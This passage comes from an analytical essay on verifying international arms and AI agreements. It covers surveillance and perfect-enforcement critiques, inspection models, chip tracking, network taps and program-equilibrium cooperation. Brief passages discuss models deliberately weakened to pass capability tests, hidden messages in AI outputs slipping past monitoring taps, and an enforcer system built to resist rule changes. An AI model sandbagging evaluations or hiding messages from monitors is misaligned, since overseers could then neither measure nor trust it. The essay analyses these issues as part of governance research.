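Sceptics of verification doubt that better inspection and automatic penalties would change how states behave. Other critics worry about the consequences if they did. These critics raise three independent objections: detecting every breach would mean watching everyone, unbreakable rules would prevent mistakes in the law from being corrected, and a permanent treaty would preserve whatever power its signatories held when they signed.

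### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. For example, a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough, anyone could have destroyed a city.

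The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. At present, police cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and states cannot reliably cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.

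Penalties that might deter a government would not deter someone willing to die to cause mass destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing, or over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. States would have to stop them before they acted. To show what this might take, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they come in and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

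A ban on a weapon that people can make at home would need a treaty, because a single lax state would endanger all the others. Inspectors enforcing a limit on missiles can concentrate on factories and silos, but inspectors enforcing this ban would have to monitor homes. Bostrom argues that if such a weapon could kill billions, the rest of the world could not accept a state that refused to monitor its citizens, even if it refused because its constitution protected their privacy.

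Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and offers "no judgment" on whether surveillance would do more good than harm. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone more guarded and conventional. But he also argues that waiting is risky, because a reliable surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. States could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, though this would create what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Requiring several independent bodies to approve its use might reduce that danger.

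Critics dispute both the threat and the remedy. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and he warned against basing policy on unlikely extremes. Past trends are weak evidence about a technology nobody has invented, but Bostrom's example is also only a thought experiment. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, tentatively rejects worldwide surveillance, partly because it could make totalitarian rule more likely and perhaps permanent.

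Surveillance might also create more of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of those who would destroy civilisation. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel isn't evidence of how common this is, but the effect could matter even if surveillance stopped 999 of every 1,000 attackers. In that case, 8 of the original 8,000 would get through, or 80 if living under surveillance made ten times as many people want to attack. Eighty is far fewer than 8,000, but perhaps still too many for civilisation to survive. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies, so that governments could find the dangerous ones before anyone developed them.

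It may also be possible to detect a breach without seeing much else. Fallon, in *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, describes technology that identifies illegal goods or files and reveals nothing about innocent behaviour. Many devices are less selective. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, points out that a device to stop cars from speeding has to measure their speed, and that someone could combine its records with other data to build a picture of the driver's life. But compulsory bars on windows would prevent burglary without collecting any information, so perfect enforcement doesn't always require total surveillance. Fallon fears perfect enforcement even without total surveillance, because a government that saw only crimes could still punish every one of them.

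### Rules that nobody can break

Rich distinguishes ordinary criminal law, under which people "shouldn't" do something, from technology that makes it so that they "can't". Rich calls a government measure of the second kind an impossibility structure. A treaty that gives all the weapons to a machine is closer to an impossibility structure than a treaty with automatic penalties, which still leaves a state free to cheat and accept the penalty.

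The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain discussed perfect enforcement in his 2008 book, *The Future of the Internet*. Designers can build rules into a digital system so that they become "self-enforcing", according to H2O, an online library of law course materials. Such rules are impossible to break, whereas Telser's self-enforcing agreements hold because nobody wants to break them. Zittrain feared that perfect enforcement might make bad rules permanent, discourage creative work and give governments too much power over their citizens, according to Stanford CIS (2010), a centre that studies law and the internet. The centre also cites an earlier concern of the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, that civil disobedience requires people to be able to disobey. For example, Rosa Parks could not have refused to give up her seat to a white passenger if the bus had been designed to make refusal impossible.

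Quieter lawbreaking may matter too. In a passage reproduced in *The Value of Breaking the Law*, the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike notes that Minnesota's sodomy laws effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001, yet the state legalised same-sex marriage in 2013. He thinks this reform, and the legalisation of marijuana in Colorado and Washington, would probably not have happened if people had been unable to break the earlier laws. Fallon goes further and argues that the US Constitution should protect some room for lawbreaking, because moral and legal progress depends on it.

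Imperfect enforcement also makes up for careless drafting. A speed limit applies to drivers who could safely go faster, and most people put up with this partly because the police don't stop everyone. Rich notes that many crimes depend on what a person intended, which a machine cannot measure perfectly. A device that prevents such crimes must therefore block some legal acts, miss some illegal ones, or both. A court can excuse someone after the event, but it can't restore an opportunity the device has taken away.

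AI could make the rules themselves far more precise. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, discusses a proposal for laws that software would tailor to each person and moment, such as a limit of 51.2 miles per hour for one experienced driver on a rainy Tuesday. Günther has two main worries. The state would know everyone's rules while citizens knew only their own, so they could hardly unite against an unfair one. And people who never had to decide whether to obey might lose the ability to judge whether a rule was right. In *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, which Günther quotes, Mulligan (2008) expected perfect enforcement to make it harder for society to build momentum against unjust or unwise laws.

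Strict enforcement can also help people get rid of a rule they dislike, because it makes them notice the rule. In the 1970s, American regulators briefly required new cars to have a device that stopped anyone from driving without a seatbelt. As Rich recounts, the public was so angry that Congress quickly prohibited regulators from requiring it. Marlinspike's examples are also all laws that many readers will be glad to see gone, whereas most tax fraud has probably taught people nothing. The danger of perfect enforcement seems to depend on whether people can still complain about a rule and change it once they can no longer break it.

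The argument applies only partly to treaties. Nobody needs to see a ban on engineered pandemics violated to know that the ban is wise. But a treaty might limit the computing power used to train an AI system, as a rough measure of how dangerous the system will be. If researchers then learned to build equally dangerous systems with a tenth of the computing power, the limit would not cover those systems. If the danger turned out to come from something other than computing power, the limit would block useful work for no reason. Small violations might reveal such mistakes, but so might a regular review, which is safer.

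### Power as it stood on the day of signing

Even a well-written treaty with no intrusive monitoring could preserve an unjust distribution of power. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, political progress might end, because the regime could forbid the experiments that would reveal a better way. An illegitimate power could also provide protection against black balls. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose order on everyone else would suffice.

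A treaty can satisfy every signatory and still harm people who had no say in it. Suppose a country has 100 to divide each year between its ruler and its citizens. The citizens would have a 40 percent chance of winning a revolt, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A revolt is therefore worth 40 − 10 = 30 to the citizens, so the ruler must leave them at least 30 to prevent one. Now suppose two such rulers sign a treaty whose enforcer protects both governments from being overthrown. Revolts can no longer succeed, so each ruler can take the full 100 and gain up to 30 a year, even if the two countries were never likely to fight each other.

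The treaty can have this effect without mentioning revolts, because a machine that keeps weapons from anyone who might attack another state will also keep them from rebels. *Freeing Thucydides* recognises this danger when it warns about AIs that are loyal to leaders personally. But the calculation shows that rulers might want such an enforcer solely to prevent revolts, so their enthusiasm for a treaty is poor evidence that it serves their people.

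### A dispute among AI companies

In November 2026, leaders of American AI companies argued publicly about how much power people should hand to AI. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted an earlier interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

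Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "I want people to have the agency over the future" and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

Amodei denied holding the view critics were attacking. In a post that Castro quotes, he argued that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In a follow-up by Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood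 by its original report.

All three executives have publicly opposed letting AI govern society. But a treaty enforcer would not fit neatly on either side of Amodei's line. Checking whether a state has exceeded a limit looks like a task, whereas deciding to disable that state's army is an act of government, even if the machine is only following rules that people wrote years earlier. States that accepted the enforcer would also be giving up some self-determination for security.

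### Strict rules in ordinary states

Defenders of strict enforcement can point out that free countries already have a lot of it. Morse (2019) finds that automated systems are central to most regulatory regimes, including tax, banking and environmental law. West Germany required steering locks on new cars to prevent theft. None of this turned those countries into total surveillance states. Perfect prevention can also be kinder than punishment, because people who can't commit a crime don't go to prison for it.

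Leaving a rule unenforced can also do harm. Stanford CIS discusses Zittrain's question of whether we would really decline to switch off murder if we could. Rich observes that much of society wants to prevent the most serious crimes by almost any means, but feels that people should have a fair chance of getting away with minor ones. The case for tolerating violations is weakest for the most important agreements, because a single breach of a ban on weapons that could kill billions might leave nobody to learn from it.

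Still, the domestic examples are reassuring partly because someone can overrule the enforcement mechanism. Congress could get rid of the seatbelt device because the device had no power over Congress. But there might be no one who could overrule an enforcer strong enough to bind every great power. Whether strict treaty enforcement would be tolerable therefore depends on two questions that researchers can investigate.

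How widely monitoring must reach depends on what a dangerous breach requires. Researchers could work out the smallest team and the most ordinary equipment capable of one, then count how many people have access to such equipment. If a breach needs a huge data centre, inspectors can leave homes alone. Governments can sometimes also reduce the number of places they must monitor. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. The first objection becomes much stronger if millions of people own equipment that can do dangerous work.

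**Can change be built in?** A treaty that the parties can easily revise may bring back the commitment problem, because a rising state will demand new terms as soon as it is stronger. But the treaty may not have to last forever. In the earlier example, war now was worth 60 a year to the declining state, and the proposed split gave it 70. Suppose an enforcer guarantees that split for n years, after which the rising state takes all it can and leaves its rival 30. With a discount factor of 0.9, the declining state's yearly average is

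70(1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 30 × 0.9ⁿ,

which exceeds 60 once n reaches 14. A guarantee of fourteen years would therefore be enough to prevent war now. A more patient state would need a longer one, and at a discount factor of 0.99 it would need 138 years. The enforcer would also have to give up its power on time, even if a party that benefited from the old terms wanted it to stay. Engineers could test this on a small scale by building a system that resists every attempt to change its rules early, then checking whether it reliably accepts an authorised change when the date arrives.

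## Can inspectors see enough without seeing too much?

Leak-free inspection has the best-developed theory of the four devices that optimists rely on. Inspections that expose cheating can also expose military secrets, a conflict that Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. Their formal model lets analysts work out how much inspection a deal needs and how much the parties can accept.

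### A floor and a ceiling

The model has two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. In each period the monitoring state either starts a costly conflict (a war or an arms race) or offers a division of what they are disputing. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. It can then secretly invest in new weapons. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state still notices the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present.

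Without a deal, the arming state invests and keeps inspectors out. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that it excludes them because whatever they learned would help the other side in a conflict. It isn't trying to hide the weapons programme, which everyone expects. In a deal, the arming state agrees not to invest, and the monitoring state offers it a larger share but withdraws the offer if it detects cheating.

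Suppose the two states have 10 to divide each year and a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 today. A secret programme costs 3 a year and has a 40 percent chance of succeeding within the year. Conflict is worth the following:

| | Monitoring state | Arming state |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict before the new weapons exist | 50 | 30 |
| Conflict after the new weapons exist | 10 | 80 |

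With these numbers, the monitoring state would rather start a conflict than let the programme continue. A deal therefore saves 100 − 80 = 20. The monitoring state can offer all 20 to its rival, raising the rival's share to 50.

From next year on, keeping the deal is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45 to the arming state. If it cheats for a year, it can expect

−3 + 0.9[0.4 × 80 + 0.6(30τ + 50(1 − τ))] = 52.8 − 10.8τ.

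Cheating stops being worthwhile once τ reaches about 72 percent. That is the floor, the least openness that deters cheating.

The ceiling exists because inspectors may learn where the air defences are weak or how few shells are in the depots, which makes conflict more attractive to the monitoring state. The arming state can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, so it won't accept a future worth less than 46.7 (the value of that option, allowing for discounting). This leaves at most 53.3 for the monitoring state. If inspection raises the value of conflict to the monitoring state above 53.3, that state will do better by fighting with what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The arming state foresees this and refuses to sign.

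A deal is possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling. Suppose thorough inspection makes conflict worth 2 points less to the arming state and 2 points more to the monitoring state. The deal can then offer the arming state only 48 points, so the floor rises to 79 percent, but a deal is still possible. If every inspection that catches 72 percent of attempts shifts 4 points, no deal will work.

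The trade-off between verifying a treaty and exposing military secrets depends on what the treaty bans. To check a ban on producing fissile material, inspectors visit a small number of large reactors and enrichment plants. Turning that material into bombs is a smaller operation that a state could carry out at many military bases, and it looks much like testing conventional explosives. Inspectors would have to see far more of the country's defences to be equally confident that it wasn't making bombs.

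If inspection reveals whether the state is complying and nothing else of military use, the ceiling disappears. Coe and Vaynman prove that the two states can then always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. Detection never has to be certain. A deal is possible even if the arming state could build a decisive weapon quickly and its rival would respond slowly and ineffectively. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheats only starts the same race that would have happened without a deal. Neither side loses any military advantage by signing, and both save money for as long as the deal lasts.

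This is the best formal support for AI-assisted inspection. The states need not be friendly, and the inspectors can miss some violations. Optimists need a way to raise τ without making conflict more attractive to the monitoring state. Coe and Vaynman discuss one possibility, a neutral monitor that sees everything and reports only whether the state is complying. The machine that both Japan and Russia would have trusted in *Freeing Thucydides* is such a monitor. Both sides must believe that it will report cheating and that the other side cannot get into its files, as American intelligence reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

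### What the proof takes for granted

The result depends heavily on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that periods are short, so that a cheater can't get far before its rival reacts. If the secret programme had a 50 percent chance of succeeding within the year, no amount of inspection would make compliance the better choice, because cheating would be worth 46.5 even if detection were certain, while compliance would still be worth 45.

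But if the monitoring state reviews the evidence and can respond every month, the same programme has only about a 6 percent chance of succeeding before each review. A detection probability of about 8 percent a month is then enough, so a fast response can make up for poor detection. AI could help by analysing evidence within hours, though a government that takes six months to decide what to do about it would lose most of the benefit. AI may also shorten the time a violation takes. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a banned training run after someone has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

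The model also assumes that the monitoring state can always fall back on conflict and does so when it catches a cheater. If its response would be weaker, a deal may still be possible, but the monitoring state will have to offer more to get one. If it would ignore the violation, detection achieves nothing, which was Iklé's objection. The cheater may expect forgiveness, because the two states could still save 20 by reviving the deal after a violation.

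In the model, power shifts only through the arming that the treaty bans. If the arming state's economy or AI also grows quickly in ways the treaty does not cover, the old commitment problem returns and inspectors cannot solve it.

The appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm and both monitor. The main results still hold, but a severe trade-off on either side is enough to prevent a deal. This version still leaves out third countries. In practice, findings may reach the inspectors' allies or the host's, and between the world wars Britain feared that inspection would reveal British weakness to France. Two states that limit their weapons must also worry about a third that hasn't signed. China and the United States probably could not ignore other countries with large data centres.

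Frequent false alarms would also make deals harder to sustain, because a state might be penalized even if it complied. Coe and Vaynman assume that the monitoring state never sees cheating where there is none, and they say a modest error rate would change little.

False alarms are likely when peaceful and military activities look alike. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's 2023 work, as summarised by Daley, compares technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and by how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. If military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely, which raises what Coe and Vaynman call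 the floor. If the technology is also deeply integrated into industry, inspectors see more secrets, which lowers the ceiling.

Large AI data centres fall in between. The buildings are easy to spot, but the same chips can serve customers, university researchers or an intelligence agency.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Inspectors overseeing the dismantling of nuclear weapons want to know that an object is a real warhead, but its owner can't let them measure it because the measurements would reveal its design. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof as a way to remove this trade-off. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

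The inspectors compare the object with a reference warhead. They have good reason to think the reference is genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and hits a bank of detectors. Fewer neutrons get through the denser parts, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the owner secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring it up to an agreed total.

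For example, if 300 neutrons should reach a certain detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the owner preloads that detector with 700. Behind a genuine warhead, every detector ends up at about 1,000, so the picture is blank. If someone has removed material from the object and 450 neutrons get through, that detector reads 1,150.

The owner could preload one bank of detectors to suit a fake warhead. But the inspectors decide at random, after the preloading, which bank goes behind which object, so they have an even chance of exposing the trick in each round. A cheating owner would get through five rounds undetected about 3 percent of the time (1/32).

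The 2014 paper tested the idea in simulations. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues (2016) then built a working version, described in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, and used it to tell apart arrangements of metal blocks. The blocks stood in for warheads, so the experiment supports the principle but doesn't show how well the method would work in a weapons plant.

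The method raises τ while giving inspectors almost nothing they could use in a war, as Coe and Vaynman's result requires. But it covers only the objects the owner presents, so inspectors would learn nothing about a warhead in an undeclared bunker.

### Checking AI computing

AI verification faces the same gap between declared and hidden activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would need to confirm that the chips did the declared work and that the resulting models met the rules. They would also need to account for the rest of the chips' time and make sure that no large stock of chips was hidden.

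Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of gathering evidence. Three rely on hardware, and the other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think states could eventually be confident in such a system, but that a determined state could probably get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. The main technical options compare as follows.

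| Method | What it shows | What it may leak | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Who owns the chips and where they should be | A country's total computing power and its supply problems | Partly usable now |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present and stay there | The site's layout, staff and other projects | Usable now |
| On-chip mechanisms | What software a chip ran, or how much computing it did | Little, if the chip is secure | Years of research and deployment |
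| Network taps | Whether a data centre's traffic matches its declared work | Little, if the device works as designed | A detailed design without a hardware test |

**Chip inventories.** The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think investigators could trace all but about a million of the other 4.5 million. But investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, built from public sources, covers facilities with only 15 percent of the chips.

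New chips are easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced ones and only three firms make the memory they need. A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip must be nearby. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method works only if nobody, including the chip's owner, can learn the chip's cryptographic key.

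Large undeclared sites are also fairly easy to find unless someone conceals them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of the system to fail as dangerous AI needs less computing power.

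**On-site inspection.** Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras straight away. They argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, so they are hopeful about verification if governments want it enough. But Coe and Vaynman's arming state is afraid to give inspectors that access. If a treaty relied on inspectors because the hardware wasn't ready, states would have to reveal secrets to prove they were complying.

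Some physical measures would reveal less. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into small groups of perhaps 128, with only slow connections outside the group. Each group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not see the code. This restriction may become less useful as researchers get better at training models over slow connections.

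**On-chip mechanisms.** Chips could record what they do and produce attestations, which are signed evidence of what software they are running. It is harder to determine whether such evidence can establish how a model will behave. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties would need most are the least mature. For example, H100 chips already count the operations they perform, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not to prevent owners from falsifying them. Ansari cites estimates that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in so few companies.

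A Chinese inspector might not trust evidence from American-designed chips, and replacing them with chips that both sides trust would be slow and expensive. Some on-chip mechanisms could also turn chips off, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

**Network taps.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing a device on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the original data.

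The inspectors can later pick some of the hashes and demand the data behind them. The owner sends the data to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and reruns the declared work without showing the inspectors its contents. A fairly small sample is enough. If the owner has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks will find a false one with a probability of

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96 percent,

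however much traffic there is in total.

In this design, each side supplies some of the parts, and glass splitters copy the light in the cables so that each side can watch what the other's parts are doing. The two sides therefore don't need a processor that they both trust. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The design still has gaps. The natural randomness in AI outputs leaves room for hidden messages, which its designers consider the largest remaining problem. The taps are meant to stop an owner from secretly sending results out of the building, but they do not directly stop forbidden work inside it. They also won't work if the building has another connection that inspectors don't know about.

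A cheater will look for the weakest part of the system. If taps would catch 99 percent of violations at declared sites but inspectors have little chance of finding a hidden site, deterrence depends on the chance of finding the hidden site. Even a low chance can be enough, as 8 percent a month was in the earlier example. But that example assumed a programme that would probably take many months and a rival that could respond at once, so hidden sites are more dangerous if a violation takes only weeks.

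### Better analysis also finds more secrets

Daley argues that the same AI that detects a forbidden training run can also work out secrets from data that looked harmless. A series of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. Even a narrow report could help a rival estimate when the next model will be ready if it is combined with satellite images, hiring records and data on electricity use. The rival can also store the data and analyse it again with better AI years later.

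In Coe and Vaynman's terms, AI raises both τ and the monitoring state's value of conflict. Daley expects a feedback loop. The inspected state fears what its rival will infer, so it provides less data. The rival then becomes less sure that the inspected state is complying and asks for more access, which makes the inspected state more fearful. Domestic opponents of the treaty can speed this up by treating every remaining doubt as proof that verification has failed.

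The argument is plausible, but Daley offers no measurements of how much AI would help on each side. The argument also applies more to some methods than others. Even the cleverest analyst can't extract a warhead's design from a properly blank set of neutron counts. A rival will study satellite images with or without a treaty, so only what it learns by adding the treaty's own data should count against inspection. Daley's objection is much stronger against on-site visits, because inspectors can't help seeing things unrelated to compliance.

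Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing the system to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and to let the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole treaty against a hostile state. A useful experiment would give two teams of analysts the best available AI and the same compliance data from a real cluster. One team would look for planted violations and the other for the operator's secrets. If each new generation of AI helped the second team more than the first, Daley's fear would be justified.

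### What should inspectors measure?

Even perfect inspection is of little use if inspectors measure the wrong thing. Most proposals limit the computing power used to train a model, because large training runs need chips and electricity that inspectors can find. Daley defends this as a short-term measure but doubts that it will last. The limit becomes less effective as training gets more efficient, and it doesn't cover abilities that models can gain without more training, by spending longer on each answer.

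In November 2026, OpenAI suggested measuring the models themselves. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki had proposed industry-wide limits, with perplexity as a shared measure. A week later, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

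Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The test shows the model a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. This is attractive because a single number could apply to every company's models, whatever hardware they used.

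But predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. A limit on perplexity might encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Models might then become much more capable while their perplexity hardly changed.

The measure would also be easy to game. Companies normally want their models to do well on tests, and it is hard to make a model score above its ability. Under a capability limit, they would want their best models to do badly, which is much easier to arrange. Inspectors would have to make sure that they were testing the company's strongest model and that nobody had weakened it for the test.

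To test a model for dangerous abilities, inspectors would need access to the model itself, which may be the most valuable secret at the site. Counting chips is less intrusive but provides weaker evidence of danger. A treaty could use computing power to decide which models to test, then test only those for dangerous abilities, inside a facility that reports only a pass or a fail. This would expose fewer models, but it would miss a dangerous model trained with too little computing power to be selected for testing.

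## Would parties that read each other's code cooperate?

Inspectors can only find cheating that has already begun. If governments left some decisions to software, a rival could read its code and see in advance what it would do. Game theorists have studied this idea since the 1980s, as *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) recounts. They found that readable code can make cooperation stable even between parties that meet only once.

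### A program that cooperates only with its copy

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each state gets 3 if both comply and 1 if both arm, while a state that arms alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Now suppose that each government submits a program to choose for it, and that each program can read the other's text before acting. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered this program:

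*If the other program is identical to this one, comply. Otherwise, arm.*

If both states submit this program, both comply and get 3. If B submits any other program, A's program detects the difference and arms, so B gets 1 if its own program arms and 0 if it complies. B can no longer get 4, because that requires arming while A complies. The same is true for A. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, a set of programs that read one another before acting, where no owner would gain by replacing only its own.

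However, the programs work as commitment devices only if governments can't override them and the code each side shows is the code it runs. Once both programs have returned "comply", either government would gain 1 by overriding its own program and arming.

The copy-matching program is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, makes two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Governments could negotiate a single text, as they do with treaties now, but they would have to install every correction at the same moment.

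*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a human example of cooperation that doesn't require exact copies. Each spouse in a divorce hires a lawyer. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and fight everyone else, while tough lawyers always fight. If the lawyers know each other's type, neither spouse gains by switching from a flexible lawyer to a tough one. A program that did the same would have to recognise a suitable partner from code it had never seen.

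### A proof that makes itself true

One solution is a program that arms unless it can prove that the other program will comply when facing it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical logic to build such programs, which can cooperate even if their code differs. If its rules of proof never prove anything false, such a program never complies when its rival arms, so its owner never ends up with 0.

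The outcome is less obvious when two of these programs meet, because each will comply only if it first proves that the other will. Conditional promises can easily go wrong. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's, which no pair of prices can satisfy. Here the search for a proof seems bound to be circular, so that both programs eventually give up and arm. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that when roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members were asked what would happen, about 95 percent guessed that both programs would defect.

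In fact both comply, because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can establish, for some statement P, that if P has a proof then P is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove P itself. Let P be "both programs comply". The system can establish from the code that a proof of P would lead both programs to comply, which would make P true. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.

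The argument behind the theorem runs as follows:

1. Write a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, both programs will comply." Standard techniques in logic make this possible.
2. Suppose S has a proof. The programs can then prove S. By checking that proof, they can also prove that S has one. Together these give a proof that both programs will comply.
3. Each program complies once it finds such a proof. So if S has a proof, both programs comply.
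4. This is exactly the content of S, so the reasoning so far is itself a proof of S. Since S has a proof, both programs comply.

Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extended the result to limited searches, and Critch and colleagues used it to study programs that check only proofs of up to k characters. If k is large enough, two arm-by-default programs still comply, even if they are written in different programming languages. If k is too small, both arm, and neither is exploited.

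Cooperation doesn't require certainty either. Suppose each program looks for a proof that the other will comply with a probability of at least q, and complies with probability q if it finds one. Then both comply with a probability of at least 2q − 1, which is 90 percent when q is 95 percent.

The search could be very slow if a program tries every possible text in alphabetical order, because the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that programs can try promising proofs first, and that two arm-by-default programs could finish in a fraction of a second if they started with the right one. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers it hopeless in practice to verify arbitrary programs written by an adversary. But a state that wants the deal has a reason to make its code easy to check, because an arm-by-default program won't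 comply if it can't check the other side's code. The harder problem is that a large neural network may be difficult to check even if its owner wants to cooperate.

Programs that comply by default can also end up arming. Suppose a program complies unless it can prove that the other will arm. When two such programs meet and their searches are long enough, both arm. A proof that both will arm would make both of them arm, so by the same theorem such a proof exists. This is surprising because the comply-by-default program looks friendlier and never arms against a rival that complies.

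Critch and colleagues warn that two organisations may get along only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal, so their cooperation could collapse when they open up. The paper suggests that each organisation first adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. Governments don't reason by formal proof, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that transparency could damage a peace that depends on giving rivals the benefit of the doubt.

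### Running the other program

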